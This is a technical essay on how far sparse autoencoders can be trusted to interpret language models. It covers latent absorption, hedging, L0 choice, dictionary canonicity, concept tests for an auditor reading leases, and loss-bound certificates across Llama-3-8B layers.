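Absorption, which makes a "starts with S" latent fail to activate on the word "short", is harder to notice. It can happen whenever one feature always comes with another, as "is the word *short*" always comes with "starts with S". If these two features have directions $t$ and $s$, the activation on "short" contains $s + t$. A readable dictionary would have a latent for each feature and use both on this word. But the SAE can change the direction of the "short" latent from $t$ to $s + t$ and switch off the "starts with S" latent on that word. This gives exactly the same reconstruction with one active latent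 instead of two, so any pressure towards fewer active latents favours the change. The "starts with S" latent now activates on words that start with S, except "short". Its strongest examples still all start with S, so its description won't include the exception.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that the main latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but missed "short", which the model could spell. The direction of the "short" latent overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing its contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction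 before removing its contribution.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only when the main latents did not activate at all and a single other latent activated in their place. They found that first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. A latent with low recall can look perfect to someone who reads only the texts that activate it.

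Hedging comes from having too few latents. Suppose the model represents legal language and contractual obligation as two perpendicular features of strength one, and obligation occurs only within legal language. Legal language occurs alone on 30% of tokens, both features occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has only one latent for both features. If its direction is exactly the legal one, the SAE misses the obligation feature on 10% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction to about 0.96 parts legal and 0.29 parts obligation lowers the error to about 0.07, so training produces this mixed latent.

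*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) works through a case with these probabilities and finds that a penalty on the latent's activation doesn't move the minimum. In the paper's one-latent experiments, the latent contained none of the missing feature when the features were independent, but contained a negative component of it when the features tended not to occur together.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had mixed in parts of features the dictionary lacked, they should shift once those features get latents of their own. This happened in Gemma-2-2B at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536, and most strongly at 4,096 and below. In one SAE, a new latent tracked links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest share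 of the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary widens, but the researchers warn that narrowing it makes hedging worse.

An L0 set too low produces similar mixtures even in a dictionary with enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They started another SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution, so that the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents included a negative amount of it. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative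 amount of a Harry Potter feature.

In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Someone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. Raising the L0 late in training didn't fully repair an SAE that had started with too low an L0.

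Latents that mix in some of the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the similarity between latents can help show whether an SAE's L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at a range of L0 values and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. In the artificial data, similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents worked best near that same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For one layer, similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test more for ruling out values that are much too low than for picking an exact one.

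An L0 of about 200 may not be right for every concept, however. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope had the best F1 at an L0 of 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. But the two results come from different SAEs, and the first-letter study tested single latents on one kind of task, while the later work tested groups of latents on more than a hundred. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. An SAE's L0 can therefore justify more or less suspicion, but it doesn't replace testing the concept itself.

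### Whether larger dictionaries settle on the same features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries don't converge on one correct list of features. If they did, these problems would be less worrying. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

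One test of completeness is to move latents between SAEs of different widths trained on the same model. If adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information that was already there. On GPT-2 small, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text that activated this latent, compared with 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error rose by only half as much on that text. The smaller SAE seems to be missing a latent for the phrase, since a generally poor fit would have raised its error on other text too.

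To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, treating each direction as an activation to reconstruct. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When shown only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

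If a language model represents three colours and three shapes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover them with six latents, but each coloured shape then activates two. With nine latents, one for each combination, each coloured shape activates only one. Training an SAE to keep few latents active therefore pushes a large SAE towards a single latent for "blue square", even if the model represents blue and square separately.

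The evidence against atomic latents is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving much of each latent unexplained. A real feature for Einstein might also point partly towards science and Germany because related features are close together, not because it is a sum of them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a true list. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed list, and prove that even a dictionary much too small for the list recovers its most frequent members, if the number of active latents is right. More precisely, a feature with frequency $p_i$ is certain to be recovered by a well-trained dictionary of width $m$ when

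$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of everything beyond the $m$ commonest features. As $m$ grows the sum shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer features. It is a weak guarantee, which may cover only a small fraction of the dictionary, though their simulations recovered far more.

They tested the theory on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, and latents for common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation.

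Peng and colleagues also predict that a broad latent lost to splitting should return as the SAE grows. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one latent, the SAE learns a mixture of all three. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single latent is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately. They found this pattern in latents for texts starting with "a". In a 2,048-latent SAE, the best latent for "a" was active on 24% of the cases starting with "ab" and 34% of those starting with "ap". At 131,072 latents, the figures were 95% and 93%. The dip in coverage disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so they suspect that over-strict sparsity causes much of the splitting.

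The two sets of findings conflict less than the conclusions do. Leask and colleagues asked whether large dictionaries contain latents that small ones lack, and Peng and colleagues asked whether the latents in small dictionaries survive in large ones. Their findings can both be true if there is a stable core of common features and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They disagree about whether more width eventually separates combinations like "blue square" or produces more of them. Leask and colleagues kept L0 at about 35–44 at all widths of their GPT-2 SAEs, which would encourage such combinations according to Peng and colleagues' account.

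I lean towards the stable core, but the evidence for it comes from embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text and are trained to place related texts close together. A language model's residual stream has a vector for every token and also holds the information the model needs to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Their matching rule is also lenient. It accepts a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a latent could persist at every width without cleanly representing any single feature of the model. Retraining with a new random seed can also change the latents, and varying the width doesn't test for that.

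### Training on one kind of text

If frequency determines which concepts get latents, one remedy is to train the SAE on text where the concept is common. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Gemma Scope's general SAEs.

At a similar L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general SAEs. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the ear and fractures of the femur. O'Neill and colleagues' examples from a general SAE include latents for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". A linear function of the activation also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, as one would expect if their dictionaries were missing fewer directions.

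The comparison favours the medical SAEs because it uses the kind of text they trained on. The latents in the two lists are also only examples. O'Neill and colleagues didn't take a list of diseases and count how many had a latent in each dictionary. So they have good evidence of better reconstruction within medicine, but only suggestive evidence of better concept coverage. A medical dictionary also shouldn't be expected to cover concepts outside medicine, such as leases.

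The form of the training text can matter as much as its subject. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs had latents for refusing a request when trained on chat data but not when trained on ordinary pretraining text. An SAE trained on conversations about contracts may therefore serve the auditor better than a much larger general one.

### Testing the dictionary for one concept

To test whether a dictionary covers deposits, an auditor needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, but doesn't need to know the dictionary's overall concept coverage.

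1. Collect texts that mention a tenant's deposit and texts that don't. Include near misses, such as bank deposits, mineral deposits and rent paid in advance. Label the texts before looking at any latent, and split them at random into a selection half and a test half.
2. Using the selection half, train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's original activation as input. If it also works on the test half, the layer contains information about deposits that a dictionary could capture. If it fails, the problem may lie with the layer or the probe, and a missing latent proves little about the SAE.
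3. On the selection half, find the latent and the activation threshold with the highest F1. Then try adding a second and a third latent, in case the concept has split.
4. Measure the precision and recall of that choice on the test half.
5. Read the misses, especially those that the probe got right.

The separate halves are necessary because a large dictionary has so many latents that some can match the labels by chance. If each of 16,384 latents activated on a random half of all texts, about 16 would sort ten labelled texts perfectly. Real latents activate on far fewer texts, but the problem remains. Even untrained SAEs match labels better as they get wider, so *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* subtracts the score of an untrained SAE.

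Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. Suppose a latent activates on 95% of texts that mention deposits and 5% of texts that don't. If half the test texts mention deposits, its precision is 95%. If only one in a thousand does, its precision is about 2%. The auditor should therefore also report how often the latent activates on texts without the concept, or use a test set with realistic proportions.

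The misses often point to the cause:

| What the errors look like | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The latent misses one recognisable type of case, and a second latent covers it | Splitting | Test the latents together |
| The latent misses a few particular words, each with a latent of its own | Absorption | Check whether those latents' directions overlap with the probe's |
| The latent also responds to a concept that tends to occur with deposits | Hedging, or an L0 that is too low | Try a wider SAE or one with a higher L0 |
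| The probe succeeds, but no small group of latents does | The dictionary probably lacks the concept | Train an SAE on more relevant text, or use the probe |

If there are no misses, the auditor can still put an upper bound on the miss rate. With a true miss rate of $r$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent examples is $(1 - r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

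If a latent fires on every one of 300 texts that contain the concept, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If it misses five of them, the observed miss rate is 1.7% and the upper bound is about 3.5%. Both bounds assume that the auditor didn't use the same texts to choose the latent or its threshold.

Once a latent has passed, its failure to activate is informative. The auditor can see that the lease mentions a deposit. If the latent activates on more than 99% of such leases but not on this one, the model may have represented this lease differently, and the auditor can use the probe to help check that.

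The bound applies to the average error rate over texts like those in the sample, and absorption tends to cause errors on specific words. In Australia, for example, a tenant's deposit is usually called a bond. Suppose the latent works on everything except this word, and one example in a thousand uses it. A sample of 300 then has a 74% chance of containing no such case. The bound of 1% would be correct for the sampled population, but the latent would miss almost every Australian lease. An auditor who expects Australian leases should test them separately, with another 300 examples if they need the same bound.

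## Bounding the model's loss through its reconstruction

With enough labelled leases, an auditor can put an upper bound on how often one latent misses deposits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) apply similar statistics to a whole dictionary in *From Sparse Features to Trustworthy Proxies*. They use measurements on the patched model to calculate a certificate, an upper bound on the original model's loss on new text. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. They call the certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a predictor that gives every token equal probability. They see a non-vacuous certificate with small error terms as a reason to cautiously use the SAE to interpret the model.

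Bounds like this come from research on whether large models learn general regularities or only memorise their training text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models by compressing the models' weights. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extended them to a model with 70 billion parameters. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal have an easier problem, because they fix both the language model and the SAE before drawing the test text. Neither can have overfitted to that text, so the number of parameters doesn't matter.

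### What goes into the bound

The ordinary loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A guarantee from a sample needs a limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's distribution with a uniform one, a technique they take from Lotfi and colleagues:

$$\tilde{p}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p(v) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The smoothed loss of a sequence is the average of $-\log_2 \tilde{p}(\text{correct token})$ over its tokens. It is in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the smoothed loss is 1 bit if the model is certain and right, and 17.97 bits if it gives the correct token no probability at all. The difference between these extremes is

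$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

or 16.97 bits. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this happens to be almost exactly the loss of a uniform guess, $\log_2 V$.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use 32-token sequences of English web text and keep the 64 largest latents on each token. They run the SAE on one set of sequences, the calibration text, and collect every latent that is active at least once. These latents form the pool. On a separate set of $N$ sequences they then measure three averages:

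- **Restricted loss:** the loss of a patched model that can only use latents in the pool. On each token it sets all other latents to zero, keeps the 64 largest of the rest, and continues from the resulting reconstruction.
- **Loss gap ($\epsilon$):** the absolute difference between the original model's loss on a sequence and the ordinary patched model's.
- **Mismatch rate ($\eta$):** the share of sequences on which the ordinary patched model uses at least one latent outside the pool. Pool coverage is high when this rate is low.

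### Deriving the bound

Let $R$ be a model's expected loss on new text, and call the original model $M$, the patched model $M_{\text{patch}}$ and the restricted one $M_G$. On any sequence, the original model's loss exceeds the patched model's by at most the absolute difference between them. Averaging over sequences gives

$$R(M) \le R(M_{\text{patch}}) + \epsilon$$

If a sequence uses no latent outside the pool, the restriction changes nothing, and the patched and restricted models have the same loss. On any other sequence their losses differ by at most $\Delta$, the full range. Therefore

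$$R(M_{\text{patch}}) \le R(M_G) + \Delta\,\eta$$

and, combining the two,

$$R(M) \le R(M_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

These are expected values, but researchers only have averages over a sample. Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference. If $N$ independent values all lie within a range of width $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta'$ their true mean is no more than

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

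above the sample average. Each of the three measured averages needs a margin of this kind. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so an overall 5% chance of failure has to be divided among the three.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the restricted loss was 6.206 bits, the loss gap 0.915 and the mismatch rate 0.0029:

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 16.969 \times 0.0029 = 7.17$$

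With 10,000 sequences, each of the three margins is about a quarter of a bit, and they bring the bound to 7.92 bits. A uniform guess would have a loss of 16.97 bits.

The original model's measured loss was 5.29 bits. The bound of 7.17 bits is higher mostly because it counts the loss added by the SAE twice. The patched model's loss is about 0.92 bits higher than the original's, and the loss gap then adds almost the same amount again. When the patched model does worse on nearly every sequence, as it does here, the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the loss gap, before adding the margins for mismatch and sampling.

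### Allowing for the choice of pool

The figure of 7.92 is valid for a pool that researchers fix before they look at the evaluation text. If they tried many pools on that text and kept the one with the lowest loss, the measured loss would be too optimistic, just as an F1 score is too optimistic on the texts used to choose the latent. A stricter version of the certificate makes the margin on the restricted loss hold for every pool of the same size at once. If the pool has $P$ of the dictionary's $m$ latents, there are $\binom{m}{P}$ such pools, and the margin becomes

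$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{m}{P} + \ln(3/\delta)}{2N}}$$

At layer 30 the pool has 130,700 of 131,072 latents, and the logarithm of the number of possible pools is 2,549. This raises the margin from 0.24 to 6.06 and the bound from 7.92 to 13.74, both in bits.

This penalty depends on the number of possible pools of a given size, so it is largest when the pool contains half the latents and shrinks as the pool grows beyond that. The calibration pool is nearly the whole dictionary, and choosing its 130,700 latents is the same as choosing 372 to leave out, so there are fairly few possible pools. If the pool were the entire dictionary, there would be only one possible pool and no mismatch. Using the measured loss of the ordinary patched model, the bound would then be about 7.6 bits, lower than either version with the calibration pool.

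### Results for three models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal increased the number of evaluation sequences in steps of about 1,000 until the stricter certificate fell below the loss of a uniform guess. All three models got there:

| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 24,576 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Latents outside the pool | 66 | 306 | 372 |
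| Sequences at the crossing | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Original model's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Restricted loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
| Bound on the original model without the SAE | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Certificate, pool fixed in advance | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Certificate, all pools of the same size | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

Losses and bounds are in bits. The crossing points are only descriptive, because the 95% guarantee applies to one sample size chosen in advance, not to the first success in a series of attempts.

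The model family, SAE and layer all change from one column of the table to the next, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, so the table doesn't show that larger models are harder to certify. Their earlier paper, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), had the opposite order for two of the models. Gemma-2B needed about 28,000 sequences and GPT-2 Small about 55,000, which they took as a sign that larger models learn more compressible structure. That paper replaced $\ln\binom{m}{P}$ with a simpler upper bound, $P\ln(em/P)$. For the GPT-2 pool in the table, this bound is about 24,600, while the exact value is 454. When a pool contains nearly every latent, the bound is close to the dictionary's width, so it favoured Gemma partly because Gemma's SAE was narrower.

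### Calibration text and active budget

For Llama-3-8B, the amount of calibration text made a large difference. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal built pools from increasing portions of the same text and tested each on the same 10,000 sequences:

| Calibration tokens | Share of latents in the pool | Mismatch rate | Bound, fixed pool | Bound, all pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 million | 97.75% | 0.2466 | 12.05 | 26.06 |
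| 0.56 million | 98.99% | 0.0666 | 9.00 | 19.07 |
| 1.12 million | 99.48% | 0.0179 | 8.17 | 15.79 |
| 2.24 million | 99.72% | 0.0029 | 7.92 | 13.74 |

With the least calibration text, the pool contained almost 98% of the dictionary's latents, yet a quarter of new sequences activated at least one latent outside it. A sequence has 32 tokens with up to 64 active latents each, so it can have up to 2,048 activations, and only one has to be outside the pool. The share of the dictionary in the pool is therefore a poor measure of pool coverage. The restricted loss and the loss gap barely changed between rows. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the mismatch rate was below 0.6% even with the least calibration text, and more text changed the fixed-pool bound by less than 0.1 bits.

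A larger active budget $k$ generally made the certificate easier to obtain. For the stricter version, Llama-3-8B needed about 774,000 sequences at $k = 16$, 61,000 at $k = 32$, 5,000 at $k = 64$ and 1,000 at $k = 128$. The other two models needed 4,000–5,000 sequences at $k = 16$ and about 2,000 at $k = 128$. This would be expected if more latents allow a better reconstruction. But someone then has to make sense of up to 128 latents on every token, and the certificate doesn't measure how hard that is. A researcher who raises $k$ until the certificate passes may end up with a less useful explanation.

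### Corrupted text and shuffled latents

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also corrupted the evaluation text while keeping the pools from clean text. When they replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, the certificates for all three models stayed non-vacuous, but the certificates became vacuous when every token was random.

The result for random tokens was nearly inevitable. On average, no model can beat a uniform guess at predicting tokens drawn uniformly at random, so no valid upper bound on its loss can be lower than the uniform guess's loss. The earlier paper's breakdown for Gemma-2B also shows that the reconstruction wasn't the main problem. Moving from English to random tokens raised the restricted loss from 6.39 to 18.78 bits and the mismatch contribution from 0.12 to 1.67, but the loss gap between the original and patched models fell from 0.50 to 0.14 because both were reduced to guessing.

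In that paper, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also proposed counting active latents, without the limit of 64, to detect nonsense input while the model runs. For Gemma-2B, the largest count was 3,840 on random tokens and 237 on English, and they suggested that a threshold of 500 could catch every violation. But this threshold can't reliably detect random input. The mean count on random tokens was 78 with a standard deviation of 94, so at most about 5% of the counts can be above 500.

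The shuffling test checks whether it matters which latents are active, or only how many and how strongly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used one random reordering of the dictionary throughout. If the SAE gave the "legal language" latent a value of 3, the shuffled version added 3 times the direction of some other latent instead. They reordered the pool in the same way, so its size and the number of possible pools stayed the same. The loss gap rose substantially for all three models. In the earlier paper, which used a new reordering for every token, the gap rose to about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 Small and 8.5 for Gemma-2B.

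So the reconstruction needs the right directions, and sparsity alone doesn't explain the low loss gap. But this rules out very little, because shuffling the individual numbers in the model's own activation would presumably also ruin its predictions, and many of those numbers have no readable meaning. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also concede in the later paper that a learned dictionary nobody can interpret could be just as sensitive to shuffling.

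### How much a non-vacuous certificate proves

A uniform guess is a very weak baseline, far worse than a predictor that ignores context and assigns each token its overall frequency in English. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) reports an entropy of about 10.5 bits per token for such frequencies, and smoothing with $\alpha = 0.5$ can add at most one bit. The exact value depends on the tokenizer, but Llama-3-8B's stricter bound of 13.74 bits is probably too high to show that the model beats this frequency-based predictor. The fixed-pool bound of 7.92 bits is low enough to show this.

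The weakness of the fixed-pool version is that it is very easy to pass. If the measured averages for Llama-3-8B stayed the same, about 60 sequences, or fewer than 2,000 tokens, would be enough to pass. A much worse SAE could also pass. With perfect pool coverage and unlimited text, the bound would stay below 16.97 as long as the loss gap was less than about 5.8 bits. A 5.8-bit rise in loss means the geometric mean of the smoothed probabilities has fallen by a factor of more than 50.

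The SAE is also unnecessary for showing that the model predicts well. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to Llama-3-8B's loss on the same 10,000 sequences gives a bound of 5.50 bits. The bound obtained through the SAE can never be tighter, because the patched model's loss plus the loss gap is at least as large as the original loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this, but say they aim to find out whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour to support a certificate. For that purpose, the informative numbers are the loss gap and the mismatch rate, which are harder to see once they are added to the loss. A good language model can pass with a poor SAE because the model's low loss leaves room for a large loss gap.

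An SAE might also get a good certificate by copying activations without finding anything meaningful in them. In a June 2026 preprint, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reply that even a perfect copy can fail, because reconstructing activations on new text may require latents that the calibration text never activated. I don't find this convincing, since anyone can remove the mismatch by choosing the whole dictionary as the pool. They had already noted in the earlier paper that using all of the model's own neurons gives an ordinary Hoeffding bound, which they called valid but trivial.

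In some other guarantees, understanding the model improves the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes proofs of minimum accuracy for small one-layer models that pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding how a model worked made the proofs more efficient, and the tightness of the resulting bound could be used to grade the interpretation. The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no structure to exploit, and the paper includes no test of the method on a model as complex as Llama-3-8B. The SAE certificate avoids this obstacle by sampling, but sampling also means that the certificate can hold even if the interpretation is wrong.

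Tests on ordinary tasks give a better idea of what the reconstruction loses. With the restricted reconstruction at layer 30, the easiest of the eight layers to certify, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell on three tests of commonsense reasoning: from 80.4% to 76.2% on PIQA, from 63.4% to 58.2% on HellaSwag and from 70.5% to 61.9% on WinoGrande. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the patched model lost about two-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

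### Pool coverage and false alarms

High pool coverage is not evidence of high concept coverage. If a dictionary has no latent for deposits, no lease can activate one, so its absence never counts as a mismatch. A dictionary of 1,000 very common latents could have perfect pool coverage while missing most of what the model represents. The SAEs that recovered only 7–9% of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments could also have high pool coverage.

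Low pool coverage can be misleading too. For layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal restricted the pool to latents that had occurred at least 50 times in the calibration text, which removed about 14% of the dictionary. The mismatch rate rose to 88.5%, and the fixed-pool bound went from easily non-vacuous to 22.9 bits, well above a uniform guess. Yet removing these latents had almost no effect on average. The restricted loss was 6.2065 bits, compared with 6.2064 for the full calibration pool.

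This happens because the derivation assumes the worst about every mismatch. It allows a sequence's loss to change by the full 16.97 bits if a single token uses one latent outside the pool. In practice, the restricted model gives the free place to the next-largest latent and the prediction usually changes very little. A simple remedy is to stop counting mismatches and measure the change in loss directly. The original and restricted models satisfy

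$$R(M) \le R(M_G) + \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\ell(M) - \ell(M_G)\bigr|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one sequence. The average on the right includes the damage from both the reconstruction and the missing latents, without assuming the worst about either.

A mismatch can still matter to someone reading an explanation, because the average loss hardly reflects rare latents. If a latent never activated in over two million calibration tokens, its description may also be based on few or no extracts. The auditor can check this easily by listing the latents that the lease activates and marking any outside the pool. A marked latent doesn't make the explanation wrong, but its label needs more scrutiny.

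Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say explicitly that by faithfulness they mean closeness in loss, and not the meaning or causal role of individual latents.

### A stricter threshold

In the June preprint, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal define an SAE as trustworthy relative to two numbers, $\gamma$ and $\tau$. The original model has to beat a uniform guess by at least $\gamma$, and its expected loss has to be within $\tau$ of the restricted model's. This improves on a single bound because it assesses the model and the SAE separately. But they suggest setting $\tau$ to the SAE's own measured distance from the model, which is the loss gap plus the mismatch contribution, so every SAE meets the second condition. That condition can only test an SAE if someone chooses $\tau$ before measuring the distance.

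I would therefore set a limit on the loss gap and check whether an upper bound on the gap is below it. For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.915 + 0.208, or 1.12 bits, with 95% confidence. An auditor who had set a limit of 0.3 nats (0.43 bits) would reject this SAE, even though its certificate is far below the loss of a uniform guess.

Hoeffding's margin of 0.208 bits is too wide to test a limit such as 0.1. It depends on the full range of possible losses, even if nearly all the measured gaps are close together. Maurer and Pontil's *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) uses the measured variance instead. In the form given by the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), rescaled to a range of $\Delta$, the bound is

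$$\epsilon \le \hat{\epsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\Delta\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average gap in the sample and $\hat{\sigma}$ is its standard deviation across sequences. If the standard deviation were 1 bit, 10,000 sequences would give a margin of about 0.04 bits.

A bound on the loss gap works better alongside a direct comparison of outputs, such as the share of tokens where the two models' most likely next token differs. At layer 30, this share was 33%. Because it lies between 0 and 1, it needs no smoothing, and with 10,000 sequences Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the measured value.

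The auditor should also measure these numbers on leases, because a bound from 32-token extracts of web pages doesn't cover an answer the model gives after reading a whole contract. Tokens within one lease aren't independent, so each lease counts as a single observation. With the same standard deviation of 1 bit, 300 leases would leave a margin of about 0.65 bits on the loss gap, which is more than the 0.43-bit limit. With 2,000 leases, the margin would be about 0.13 bits.

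## Choosing the layer

Public SAE collections often cover every layer of a model, so an auditor who wants to explain the lease answer has to choose a layer. That choice can determine whether an SAE passes the reconstruction checks. The 7.92-bit certificate for Llama-3-8B came from layer 30, near the end of the model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, also tried seven earlier layers and got much worse results.

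### Eight layers of Llama-3-8B

All eight SAEs had 131,072 latents and an active budget of 64. Losses and certificates in the table are in bits. The certificate column gives the values for unlimited evaluation text, where the sampling margins are zero.

| Layer | Loss gap | Same most likely token | Certificate, unlimited text | PIQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 | 48.7% | 27.3% | 50.3% |
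| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 | 48.6% | 25.2% | 50.9% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 | 50.2% | 30.6% | 52.6% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 | 59.7% | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 63.5% | 44.1% | 56.0% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 73.6% | 54.1% | 64.6% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 76.2% | 58.2% | 61.9% |
| No SAE | 0 | 100% | | 80.4% | 63.4% | 70.5% |

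A uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits, so no amount of evaluation text can produce a non-vacuous certificate at layers 4 to 16. At layers 4 and 8, the patched model scores close to chance on all three tasks (chance is 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande and 25% on HellaSwag).

Layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits, because of the pool. Its mismatch rate of 5.2% adds 0.88 bits to the certificate. If the pool were the whole dictionary, the certificate would be about 16.2 bits, which is just non-vacuous. The cutoff between layers 16 and 20 therefore doesn't separate usable SAEs from unusable ones.

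An SAE can pass the certificate even when patching it in changes most of the model's top predictions, as happens at layer 20. The stricter certificate, which allows for every pool of the same size, becomes non-vacuous there at 450,000 sequences, and the fixed-pool version would need only about 300. Yet the patched model's most likely token matches the original's only 36% of the time, and on each task the patched model loses at least half of the original's advantage over guessing. An auditor who used this SAE to explain why the model chose a particular word would usually be studying a patched model that prefers a different word.

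The improvement with depth isn't perfectly steady either. On WinoGrande, layer 24 does better than layers 28 and 30.

### Local error and amplification

An early layer could do badly because its SAE reconstructs the activation poorly or because later layers enlarge a small error. If every later layer enlarged an error by 10%, an error at layer 4 would grow about 13-fold over the 27 layers that follow, while an error at layer 30 would grow by only 10% because just one layer follows it.

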